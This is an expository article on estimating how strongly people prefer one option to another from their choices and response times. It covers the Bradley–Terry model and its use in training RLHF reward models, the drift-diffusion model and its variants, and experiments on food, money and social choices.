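# Using response times and evidence-accumulation models to learn how strongly people prefer one option to another

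## What a choice leaves out and what its timing may add

Researchers often study preferences by asking people to choose between two things, such as two snacks or two answers from a chatbot. The choice shows which option a person prefers but gives little idea of how strongly, and sometimes the strength is what matters. People tend to take longer to choose when the options are close in value, and a computer can easily record that time. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have therefore tried to use choices and response times together to estimate how much more a person values one option than the other.

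### Utility and the Bradley–Terry model

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a number such that a person prefers whichever option has the higher number. The difference between two options' numbers is the preference strength, or how much more the person values one than the other. If an apple has utility 3 for someone, a pear 2.5 and a turnip 0, she slightly prefers the apple to the pear and strongly prefers it to the turnip. Researchers can't observe these numbers directly, so they have to infer them from behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, notes that a minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, if they exist at all.

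People are also inconsistent. Someone who faces the same close question on two different days may well answer it differently. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ties this inconsistency to preference strength. It gives the probability that a person chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = utility of A − utility of B.

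This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing. A difference of 1 is whatever gap leads a person to pick the better option 73% of the time, so the model measures strength of preference relative to the noise in that person's answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process rather than a claim that human values are single numbers on a logistic curve.

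AI developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on human judgements. Lambert describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a second neural network, that scores any output. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

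The reward model's score serves as the utility. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred output 2 and the other output 1. It then gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, so the penalty is 0.31. Swapping the scores would raise the penalty to 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons. In this standard version, the person contributes only their choice to each comparison.

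### Why choices saturate

The logistic curve flattens at both ends, where choices stop being informative about preference strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A over B 99 times in 100 has a preference strength of 4.6. Someone who picks A 9,999 times in 10,000 has a preference strength of 9.2, twice as large. If each person is asked the question 30 times, and neither gets bored or remembers earlier answers, the first will answer A every time with probability 74% and the second with probability 99.7%. A researcher who sees 30 As out of 30 can safely rule out a mild preference but can hardly tell which of the two people gave those answers.

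| Preference strength | Chance of choosing A | Chance that 30 answers are all A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 74% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 99.7% |

It would take about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the first person choose B even once.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, describe an online shop that shows a user one product at a time, to buy or to skip. Users skip nearly everything, so the shop can hardly tell the products a user dislikes from the ones she nearly bought. More generally, for a choice-only method, which uses the answers and ignores their timing, the information in a question is proportional to the variance of its answer. If +1 stands for A and −1 for B, that variance is 1 when the person is equally likely to give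 either answer, and about 0.04 when she picks A 99 times in 100. So a researcher needs roughly 25 times as many answers to measure the strong preference as precisely as the close one.

Most feedback datasets contain far fewer than 25 answers to each question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that, because of the cost, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each when it trained InstructGPT, an early language model to use RLHF. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with three to five judgements on each of more than 40,000 comparisons. But those judgements came from different people, so their agreement depends on how widely people share a preference as well as on how strongly each person holds it.

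With one answer per question, the Bradley–Terry formula by itself has no sensible solution. If a person chose A over B once and nothing else constrains the two utilities, a larger gap between them always fits better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that reward models avoid this problem in practice because a neural network tends to give similar outputs similar scores, so each comparison limits how the network can score the others. A reward model trained only on choices therefore picks up some information about preference strength, as it did in the paper's simulations. The paper describes this information as indirect and often weak, which seems fair, since it depends on how the network happens to generalise.

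Collecting more choices would not always reveal how strong a preference is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two hypothetical comparisons. In the first, the outputs differ only in that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one output gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better output nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same strength, however much data it was given. This matters because training often improves a language model on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the direction of each preference can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

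### Why strength matters

The clearest case is a gamble. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action, with a consistently mediocre result, and a risky one that usually turns out well and occasionally ends in catastrophe. To put numbers on it, let the mediocre result have utility 0 and the catastrophe −20, and let the risky action succeed nine times in ten. If the good result has utility 1, the risky action is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, and the safe action is better. If the good result has utility 5, the average is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the risk is worth taking. Yet the person ranks the three results in the same order both times. A list of which result she prefers to which would be identical, and would be no use for making this decision. (The calculation does need an extra assumption, namely that the utilities behind her choices between certain results are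 also the right ones to average over uncertain results.)

Preference strength is useful even when nothing is at risk, because it can help predict choices between options a person has not compared. Suppose she prefers A to C by 3 units and A to B by only 0.5. Then B must be worth 2.5 units more than C, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she would choose B over C about 92% of the time. A researcher who knew only that she prefers A to both couldn't tell whether she prefers B or C. Predicting such choices is the more common benefit for a reward model, which has to score outputs that no human has compared.

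### Asking directly, or timing the answer

The obvious remedy is to ask people how strongly they feel, and several groups have done so. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave people a slider to show how much they preferred one robot movement to another. Two user studies suggested that the robot learned more effectively from the slider than from plain choices. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the winner as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for the better of two outputs, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, though some advantage was to be expected because only the first model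 was trained on any amounts.

So asking people directly how strongly they prefer an option can work and need not be expensive, but people use scales in different ways, and the same person may not use one consistently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one company mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their staff differently, although the second group may have had easier prompts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at scores out of 100 for single outputs and found one annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. That was an extreme case, but in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Developers often discard ratings of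 preference strength anyway, and according to Lambert, the most common practice is to record only a winner and a loser. Meta used the ratings for Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap in score where the preference was stronger, but the Llama 3 team dropped this after seeing diminishing improvements.

Recording response times requires no extra questions or effort from the person who answers. In the online shop, a user who skips one product in half a second and another after four seconds has made the same choice twice, but she was probably closer to buying the second. Li and colleagues draw on a finding from psychology that people tend to respond faster when their preference is stronger. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until there is enough to decide, describes this pattern mathematically.

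Response time is the time from when a question appears to when the person answers. Part of it, which psychologists call the non-decision time, goes on reading, perceiving the options and moving a hand to click. The rest is the decision time, during which the person compares the options. If she answers after 2 seconds and spends 0.6 seconds of that reading and clicking, her decision time is 1.4 seconds. The decision time is the part that should reflect preference strength, but a computer records only the total, so a researcher has to estimate the non-decision time and subtract it. Li and colleagues assume that the non-decision time is the same for every question a given person answers. That seems reasonable for pictures of snacks, but much less so for pairs of long chatbot answers, where reading may take up most of the time.

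Even when decision time is measured perfectly, many things besides a close preference can make a decision slow. Kaufmann and colleagues name the annotator's own pace and the complexity of the task. A reader may spot the spelling mistake at a glance but need a full minute to recognise that the medical advice is dangerous. Anyone who took speed as a sign of strong preference would then conclude that she cared more about the spelling.

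## How the drift-diffusion model links preference strength, choice and time

People can answer slowly because they only slightly prefer one option, because they are cautious, or because the question is long. The drift-diffusion model represents each of these causes with a separate parameter. It also makes precise the idea that close decisions take longer, with one short formula for how often a person chooses each option and another for their average response time.

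### A running total between two barriers

The model assumes that a person gathers evidence gradually before making a decision. A woman choosing between an apple and a pear may remember a mealy apple, notice that she is thirsty and wonder how ripe the pear is. *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, a set of lecture slides (Strzalecki, 2023), lists outside signals and the person's own introspection and memory as sources of such information. Some of it favours the apple and some the pear, and she keeps a running total of the difference. When the total favours one fruit strongly enough, she chooses that fruit.

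In a simple version of the model, a person choosing between an apple and a pear adds 1 for each piece of evidence in favour of the apple, subtracts 1 for each piece in favour of the pear, and stops at +10 or −10. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) simulated random walks like this in *The Diffusion Decision Model*. An exact calculation shows that if 60% of the evidence favours the apple, she chooses it 98% of the time and needs 48 steps on average. If only 55% does, she chooses it 88% of the time and needs 76 steps. With evenly balanced evidence, she needs 100 steps and is equally likely to choose either fruit. She can save time by stopping at +6 or −6 instead. In the 55% case, she then needs 32 steps but chooses the apple only 77% of the time.

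The drift-diffusion model makes the steps so small and frequent that the total moves continuously. It starts at 0, and after time t, if nothing has stopped it, it stands at

X(t) = vt + B(t).

The drift v is the average speed and direction of the total. Researchers who study preferences usually set it equal to the utility of A minus the utility of B, so its size is the preference strength. B(t) is the noise, a random wobble called Brownian motion, with mean 0 and variance t. If v = 1, the total would average 1 after one second but still be below zero about one time in six. The person chooses A (c = +1) if the total reaches the barrier +a first, and B (c = −1) if it reaches −a first. The decision time is how long the total takes to reach a barrier, and the response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

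Setting the variance of the noise to 1 per unit of time is a convention. Some convention is necessary because doubling the drift, the barrier and the standard deviation of the noise together would leave every choice and time unchanged, so we could not estimate all three from any data. Conventions differ between authors. Ratcliff and McKoon, for example, put the barriers at 0 and a and start the total somewhere in between, so their a is the whole distance between the barriers, twice the a used here.

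### Deriving the two formulas

The formula for choice follows from turning a path upside down. Take any path that ends at +a. Its mirror image ends at −a after exactly the same time. To compare how likely the two are, cut the path into tiny steps. Each step has a normal distribution with an average of v times its duration, and it follows that a move of x is e^(2vx) times as likely as a move of −x. Multiplying over all the steps adds up the exponents. The steps sum to a, so the path to +a is e^(2av) times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every path, the odds of choosing A over B are e^(2av) to 1, and

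P(c = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)).

This argument does not depend on the duration of the path, so the odds are the same among answers that took half a second as among those that took three seconds. For a given v and a, choice and decision time are therefore statistically independent. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) proves the same result and shows that it depends on the barriers staying fixed throughout the decision.

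For the mean time, it helps to remember that distance is speed multiplied by time. The noise averages out to zero, so when the person stops, the total has on average moved v times the mean decision time. (This relies on her being unable to foresee the noise when she decides whether to stop.) But at that moment the total is either +a or −a, so its average is a multiplied by the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. That difference in probabilities equals tanh(av), the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing by v gives

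mean decision time = a × tanh(av) / v.

At v = 0 the formula for the mean time becomes 0/0, but tanh(av) is approximately av when v is small, so the mean time approaches a² as v approaches 0.

### What the formulas predict

The table shows the predictions for a person with a = 1. The standard deviation, which comes from a longer formula, measures how much her decision time varies when she answers the same question repeatedly.

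| Preference strength (v) | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

When a preference is already strong, strengthening it further barely changes the choice probabilities but still shortens the decision time. Between v = 2 and v = 3, the chance of choosing A rises by less than two percentage points, while the mean time falls by nearly a third. If v then doubles to 6, the chance can rise by only another quarter of a percentage point, but the mean time halves to 0.17. With a preference this strong, the total moves almost straight to its barrier, so the mean time is close to a/v, the distance divided by the speed.

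At the top of the table, by contrast, going from indifference to v = 0.5 changes the choice probability by 23 percentage points but the mean time by only 8%. Response times are therefore poor at distinguishing a slight preference from none, while choices do this well.

The two people described earlier, who would choose A 99 times in 100 and 9,999 times in 10,000, would probably both give 30 As in 30 answers. With a = 1, their drifts would be 2.3 and 4.6, and their mean decision times would be 0.43 and 0.22. A researcher who could measure decision time would therefore have a good chance of telling them apart over 30 answers each. One answer each would not be enough, because the standard deviations are a large fraction of the means. The researcher also needs the choices to know which option each person prefers, because drifts of +2 and −2 produce the same distribution of times.

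Without response times, the drift-diffusion model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with utility gap d = 2av. Economists call the same formula the logit model, and Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, see this as one reason for economists to take an interest in the drift-diffusion model. Because d depends only on the product of a and v, choices alone cannot separate strength of preference from caution. For example, a quick person with v = 1 and a = 1 and a cautious person with v = 0.5 and a = 2 both have d = 2 and choose A 88% of the time, although the quick person's preference is twice as strong relative to the noise in her evidence. Their mean decision times differ by a factor of four, at 0.76 for the quick person and 3.05 for the cautious one.

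Caution can also mislead anyone who looks only at response times, because it slows responses even when the evidence is just as strong. Many people slow down as they age, for example. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) report in *Diffusion Decision Model* that, in many laboratory tasks, the drift does not fall with age, but older adults set their barriers further apart and have longer non-decision times.

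A low drift and a high barrier both make answers slower, but researchers can tell them apart because a low drift makes choices less consistent and a high barrier makes them more consistent. The spread of decision times also helps distinguish them. In the model, as in most experiments, decision times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow answers. Ratcliff and McKoon compare the time by which a person has given 10% of her answers with the time by which she has given 90%. A lower drift typically lengthens the 90% time by about four times as much as the 10% time, and a higher barrier by about twice as much.

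In one test of the model, 15 students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Accuracy fell from 94% on the easiest displays to 58% on the hardest. The slowest responses became as much as 300 milliseconds slower and the fastest less than 40 milliseconds slower, roughly as the model predicts when only the drift changes.

### From memory tests to snacks

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to decide between two hypotheses by taking observations one at a time and stopping once the evidence was strong enough. In *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, Wang and Zaman (2016) trace the drift-diffusion model from Wald's work, through the random-walk models that psychologists built in the 1960s and 1970s, to the continuous version that Roger Ratcliff published in 1978.

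In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, Ratcliff (1978) set out to explain how people decide whether a word was on a list they had studied. He described comparing the test word with a remembered word as a count of features that goes up for each match and down for each mismatch. The drift was the "relatedness" of the two words. A person compares the test word with all the remembered words at once, and answers yes as soon as one comparison reaches its match barrier, but no only when every comparison has ended in a mismatch. This accounted for why people are slower to reject words that resemble studied ones. In an earlier experiment that Ratcliff discusses, people took 60 milliseconds longer to reject a synonym of a studied word than an unrelated word, and 120 milliseconds longer to reject a word that sounded the same as a studied word.

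Over the next two decades psychologists used the model for many other quick judgements. In *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) mention deciding whether two strings of letters match, whether a string is a real word and how numerous a set of objects is. In 1993 Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend applied the idea to preferences in decision field theory, which describes choices between gambles and other uncertain prospects. In their theory, a person's attention jumps from one possible payoff to another, and she adds up each prospect's momentary advantages. Under time pressure she lowers her barrier, so she may choose a prospect that looked good at first but that she would have rejected if she had thought for longer. By 2010 several groups were applying drift-diffusion models to choices between foods, with the drift depending on how much the person liked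 each food.

Applying the model to foods required assuming that the drift equals the difference in utility between the options. An experimenter who shows people moving dots controls the strength of the evidence and knows which answer is correct, but no one can directly observe how strongly a person prefers crisps to chocolate. Echenique and colleagues point out that in economics the utility difference, which plays the part of the stimulus, is what researchers are trying to estimate. The link between drift and utility is therefore a hypothesis, which experimenters usually test by asking people to rate the options separately.

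Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the drift-diffusion model only for decisions that people make in a single stage and in less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. The students in Wang and Zaman's polls took over 3 seconds to choose between two films, composers or landmarks, and comparing two long chatbot answers takes longer still and probably involves several stages. The formulas may still be a useful approximation for such decisions, but evidence from quick judgements is not enough to justify using them this way.

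### When right and wrong answers take different times

Because choice and time are independent in this model, a person should be as quick when she chooses the option she rates lower (the "wrong" choice) as when she chooses the one she rates higher (the "right" choice). According to Ratcliff and McKoon, data almost always contradict this. Wrong answers tend to be slower than right ones when a task is difficult and people are trying to be accurate, and faster when it is easy and people are hurrying.

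Ratcliff's solution in 1978 was to let the drift vary from one occasion to the next. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with two equally common drifts. On high-drift occasions, right and wrong answers both take 400 milliseconds on average, and 5% of answers are wrong. On low-drift occasions, both take 600 milliseconds on average, and 20% are wrong. Four-fifths of the errors therefore come from low-drift occasions, so errors average 560 milliseconds overall and right answers average 491.

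A different kind of variation, in the starting point, explains fast errors. A person may begin slightly inclined towards one option, perhaps because she chose it last time. In another of Ratcliff and McKoon's examples, she errs 20% of the time when she starts near the wrong barrier and 2% when she starts far from it. About ten in eleven of her errors therefore happen when the total has only a short way to go, so most of them are fast. With both kinds of variation, the model can produce fast errors under time pressure and slow errors when the same person takes more care.

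A varying drift makes sense for preferences because people's appetites change. It also removes an odd implication of the basic model, that anyone with even a slight preference would choose with perfect consistency if she were cautious enough. A person who wants the pear more than the apple on one day in ten will not choose the apple every day, however long she thinks.

Strzalecki calls this repair ad hoc, and Fudenberg and colleagues object that it has no basis in a theory of optimal learning. Ratcliff and colleagues reply that psychologists readily accept a similar assumption in signal detection theory, the standard account of how people detect faint stimuli, where the strength of a signal varies from trial to trial. They also cite an experiment in which people judged whether pictures showed faces or cars. Researchers split the answers into two groups by the brain activity just before them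 and found clearly different drifts in each group. This seems a good reply for perception, but it leaves open how much the drift varies when people choose what they like.

### Why stopping at a barrier can be sensible

A person who wants to choose well without wasting time has to keep deciding whether thinking longer is worth the time. If she knows that one option is better by 1 unit but has no idea which, and the noise is also 1 unit, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is twice the running total. At a total of +1 the odds are 7.4 to 1, so with a barrier of a = 1 she stops when she is 88% sure.

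If every second of delay is equally bad for her, the best rule is a constant barrier. Suppose that after a long time her total is back near zero. She knows the options differ, so she can only conclude that noise has hidden the difference. Each option is again equally likely to be the better one, as at the start, and another second of thought would be as informative as the first. So if it was worth starting to think, it is still worth continuing.

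This reasoning fails for most preferences, because people seldom know in advance how far apart two options are. Fudenberg and colleagues model a person who is uncertain about this difference as well as about which option is better. She starts with a normally distributed belief about the utility of each option, receives a noisy stream of evidence about both, and loses a constant amount of utility for every second she spends deciding. If her total is near zero after a long time, the likely reason is that the options are about equally good, rather than bad luck. Further thought would then gain her little, so she should stop and take either. New evidence also changes her beliefs less and less as it accumulates. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best barrier falls toward zero, in the long run in proportion to 1/t.

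Their account also explains why someone who is nearly indifferent takes longer to decide, even though she has little to lose by tossing a coin. She has to think about the options before she can know that she is nearly indifferent.

A falling barrier makes slow answers less reliable even when the drift never varies. The mirror-image argument still applies to answers given at a particular time t, with the barrier's height at that time, b(t), replacing a. The odds of choosing the better option are e^(2v·b(t)) to 1. Fudenberg and colleagues approximate the best barrier as b(t) = 1/(g + ht), where g and h are constants. With g = h = 1, the barrier is 1 at the start, 0.5 after one second and 0.25 after three. For a drift of 1, the fastest answers are right 88% of the time, those after one second 73% and those after three seconds 62%. A researcher who pools many different questions would see accuracy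 decline further with response time, because the quick answers come mostly from the easy questions. This additional decline would occur even with constant barriers.

The model implies that equally strong preferences can produce different response times in different kinds of question. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a choice between two houses and a choice between two lunches, with the same utility difference in each. They expect a person to take longer over the houses, because houses vary more in value and she therefore begins with more to learn. Comparing her times would wrongly suggest that her preference is weaker between the houses than between the lunches.

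To test the shape of the barrier, Fudenberg and colleagues used data from 39 hungry people who rated 70 foods, made 100 choices between pairs of them, and later had to eat one of the foods they had chosen. The researchers used the difference between the two foods' ratings as the drift. For 36 of the 39 people, the estimated barrier fell significantly over time. A simpler comparison of mean times for right and wrong choices was less decisive. Only 12 people showed a significant difference, perhaps because there were few wrong choices, but all 12 were quicker when right. The analysis compared different shapes of barrier, so it doesn't rule out a constant barrier with a variable drift, which would also produce slow errors.

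Other evidence is mixed. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a later experiment by Rahul Bhui, in which people watched moving dots and earned more when the correct answer was more obvious. A falling barrier fitted their answers better than a constant one. But Ratcliff and colleagues say that falling barriers have been tested far less than variable drift. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications on drivers and pedestrians and found that studies disagreed on whether falling barriers improved the fit. Assuming that people decide rationally can't settle the matter, because Fudenberg and colleagues prove that practically any barrier is the best one for some pattern of time costs.

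For measuring preference strength, the disagreement affects the formulas more than the basic idea. Strzalecki notes that harder choices still take longer on average with a falling barrier. But the choice probability no longer exactly follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the mean time is no longer a × tanh(av)/v, so a preference strength calculated from those equations would be somewhat distorted.

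### Attention and races

In the model described so far, the drift stays the same throughout a decision. In 2010 Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel proposed a version in which, as Echenique and colleagues explain, the drift depends on which option the person is looking at. Suppose the apple is worth 3 to her and the pear 2.5, and she counts only half the value of whichever one she is not looking at. While she looks at the apple, the drift is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 towards the apple. While she looks at the pear, it is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 towards the pear. If she divides her time equally, the total moves towards the apple at 0.375 on average. If she spends 70% of her time looking at the pear, the total moves on average towards the pear, even though she likes it less.

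Attention-dependent drift therefore links gaze to choice, which the basic model does not. The options' overall value also matters, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model. Adding ten to both utilities would make the drift swing between 6.75 towards the apple and 6 towards the pear, and such large swings tend to carry the total to a barrier sooner. People would then choose faster between two excellent options than between two mediocre ones the same distance apart in utility, and a researcher without an eye tracker could mistake the faster choice for a stronger preference. Fudenberg and colleagues show that in their model a person who could divide her attention freely would learn fastest by splitting it equally. Unequal gaze would then fall short of the ideal and could distort both her choice and her response time.

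A single total with two barriers cannot easily handle three or more options. Race models give each option its own running total, and the person chooses whichever reaches its barrier first. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) introduced the best-known example, the linear ballistic accumulator. Each total climbs in a straight line without random fluctuations, so the randomness comes from differences between decisions. This simplicity gives exact formulas for any number of options. Other versions let old evidence fade or, as Bontje and colleagues describe, let the totals inhibit one another.

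Race models and the drift-diffusion model also make different predictions for two options. In a race model, if two totals climb at 4 and 3.9 per second towards a barrier at 2, the faster one reaches it after half a second. At 2 and 1.9 per second, it takes a full second, even though the gap is the same. The drift-diffusion model predicts the same average time for both decisions because it uses only the gap. Which model does better may depend on the task. Using data on choices between smaller payments soon and larger payments later, Echenique and colleagues found that the drift-diffusion model predicted people's behaviour better than the race model they tried.

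## Experiments on whether decision time reveals preference strength

Researchers who infer preferences from response times rely on one or more of three claims, each stronger than the one before. The first is that people answer faster, on average, when their preference is stronger. The second is that one person's response times show how she ranks the options. The third is that her response time on a single choice shows how strong her preference was in that choice. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two, because averaging thousands of answers can produce a clear trend even when the individual times are mostly noise.

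### Close choices take longer on average

Psychologists have known since at least the 1930s that people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. J. F. Dashiell observed this in 1937 when he asked people which colours they liked, and Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee observed it in 1951 when they offered people bets. Peter Moffatt found the same pattern in 2005 in choices between lotteries. In 2009 Christopher Chabris and colleagues assumed that people take longer when a smaller payment soon and a larger payment later are close in value, and used response times to estimate how steeply groups of people discount the future.

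Testing whether response times follow preference strength requires a measure of strength that doesn't depend on those times. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) used ratings in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*. Eight students who had not eaten for three hours rated 50 snacks from −2 to 2, then made 750 choices between snacks with different ratings. They chose by looking left or right, and at the end had to eat a snack they had chosen. Each student did this twice, once answering only when sure and once as quickly as possible.

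| | Answering when sure | Answering as quickly as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the higher-rated snack | 83% | 76% |
| Mean response time, ratings 1 point apart | 616 ms | 433 ms |
| Mean response time, ratings 4 points apart | 517 ms | 401 ms |
| Estimated non-decision time | 379 ms | 350 ms |

Stronger preferences shortened response times by 99 milliseconds when the students took care and by only 32 when they hurried. But much of each response time was non-decision time, which the students spent on things other than comparing snacks. Subtracting the average non-decision time leaves decision times that fell from about 237 to 138 milliseconds in the careful session and from about 83 to 51 in the hurried one, a drop of roughly 40% in both. Hurrying therefore seems to have made the effect harder to see in response times without removing it.

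The estimated parameters also behaved as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Time pressure lowered the barrier by about 40% but hardly changed how much drift each rating point produced. When Milosavljevic and colleagues estimated the drift separately for each rating gap, it rose almost linearly with the gap. This is encouraging, though it rests on eight people and four sizes of gap. The same data show why comparing one person's times with another's is risky. In the careful session, the slowest student averaged 811 milliseconds and the fastest 436, a difference nearly four times as large as the effect of preference strength.

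Ratings are also an imperfect measure of preference strength. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, list slower answers to close choices among the robust findings of this research. They also describe how people's ratings of two options tend to move apart after a choice between them, especially a difficult one. A rating from before the choice may therefore understate how strongly someone prefers an option by the time she picks it.

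A linear relationship between utility and drift is less certain than the general trend. In *Motor response vigour and visual fixation patterns reflect subjective valuation during intertemporal choice*, Smith and Peters (2022) had 40 people make 192 choices each between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. As predicted, people answered faster when the two sums differed more in subjective value. Part of this relationship was built in, because the values were calculated from a model of the same choices and times. In the best-fitting version of the model, drift levelled off as the difference grew. If this is generally true, response times also have a saturation problem, since a very strong preference would produce answers hardly faster than a strong one.

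In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur (2026) made a much larger comparison, using 14 public datasets with 199,157 choices by 1,388 people. The link between stronger preferences and faster answers varied considerably across the datasets. The drift-diffusion model fitted rather poorly when people accepted or rejected a gamble or chose between two simple lotteries, but satisfactorily when each lottery had more than one non-zero prize. They conclude that a full account would also have to model how people take in the information on the screen.

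Even where the model described the response times badly, its estimates of people's preferences stayed close to estimates from choices alone, with agreement of 0.73 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that a faulty model of response times need not ruin the estimates, and that the times did not change the estimates much when there were plenty of choices.

Guo, Ikink and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, fitted the model to 125,375 choices by 669 students. They assumed that the drift was proportional to the difference in subjective value, so the large sample does not make the study a better test of that relationship. The study is more informative about how much data can be lost when response times are collected online. Of the 1,092 students who passed the attention checks, the researchers excluded 423 from this analysis because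 the students gave too many answers in under 0.3 seconds or over 10 seconds, or too often switched options before confirming.

### Finding a preference without seeing the choices

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tried to infer people's preferences from their response times. They analysed four experiments in which people usually answered within a few seconds. In two of them, 100 people in total chose between a sure amount and a gamble. In another, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger amount later. In the last, 30 people chose between ways of dividing money with a stranger. The researchers described each person's preference with a single number, such as loss aversion, which is how much more a loss matters to someone than a gain of the same size.

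For choices over time, the number was k, a measure of impatience. Konovalov and Krajbich modeled the value of x dollars in D days as x / (1 + kD). Someone with k = 0.01 would value $50 in 100 days the same as $25 now, and only someone more patient, with a lower k, would wait for the $50. Each question has a value of the number that would make a person indifferent between the options, and in all the experiments people were slowest, on average, when that value matched their own.

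It may seem impossible to learn someone's preference from times without seeing her choices, because drifts of +2 and −2 produce the same times. A single question does leave this ambiguity, but a series of questions can remove it. Suppose two people choose between $25 now and various amounts in 50 days. The patient one has k = 0.01 and the impatient one k = 0.03. If each dollar of difference adds 0.2 to the drift and both have a barrier of 1, the drift-diffusion model predicts these mean decision times in seconds:

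| Offer in 50 days | Patient person | Impatient person |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| $40 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| $60 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The patient person is slowest at $40 and the impatient one at $60, which shows roughly where each would switch from taking the money now to waiting. To get a more precise estimate, a researcher tries many values of k. Each value implies a drift for every question, which in turn predicts a distribution of response times. The researcher keeps the value that makes the observed times most probable. A cautious person or a slow reader would take longer over every question but would still be slowest at the same amount.

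The method works because the researcher already knows that $60 is better than $40. With foods, response times alone might show that someone ranks a pear between an apple and a turnip, but not whether the apple or the turnip is her favourite.

Konovalov and Krajbich compared their estimates from response times alone with estimates from the same people's choices. They also tried a simpler method, which averaged the indifference points of the 10% of questions a person answered most slowly. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

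| Preference | People | Drift-diffusion model | Slowest tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of getting less than the other person | 29 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of getting more than the other person | 30 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Impatience | 39 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Loss aversion | 37 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The simple method performed best every time. The drift-diffusion estimates in the table rest on the assumption that everyone had the same barrier and non-decision time, which is surely false. Allowing these to differ raised three of the four correlations, to between 0.53 and 0.74, but the fourth fell to 0.09. Some people also hadn't provided enough data for this, and in the experiment on impatience the procedure failed for 16 of the 39 participants. All these correlations would probably be somewhat higher if the choice-based estimates were not also noisy.

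Response times were also informative about the preferences of people who made the same choices. For each preference, Konovalov and Krajbich selected four to ten questions that most people answered the same way, and kept only the people who gave the majority answer every time. Their median response times on these questions correlated with their preferences, as estimated from the whole experiment, at 0.50 for loss aversion, 0.59 for impatience, and 0.50 and 0.84 for the two social preferences. Each group had only 19 to 26 people.

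In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide points with another person. Sixteen players each made a series of choices between two divisions. The researchers estimated each player's ideal division twice, once from decision times alone and once from choices alone, and the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83.

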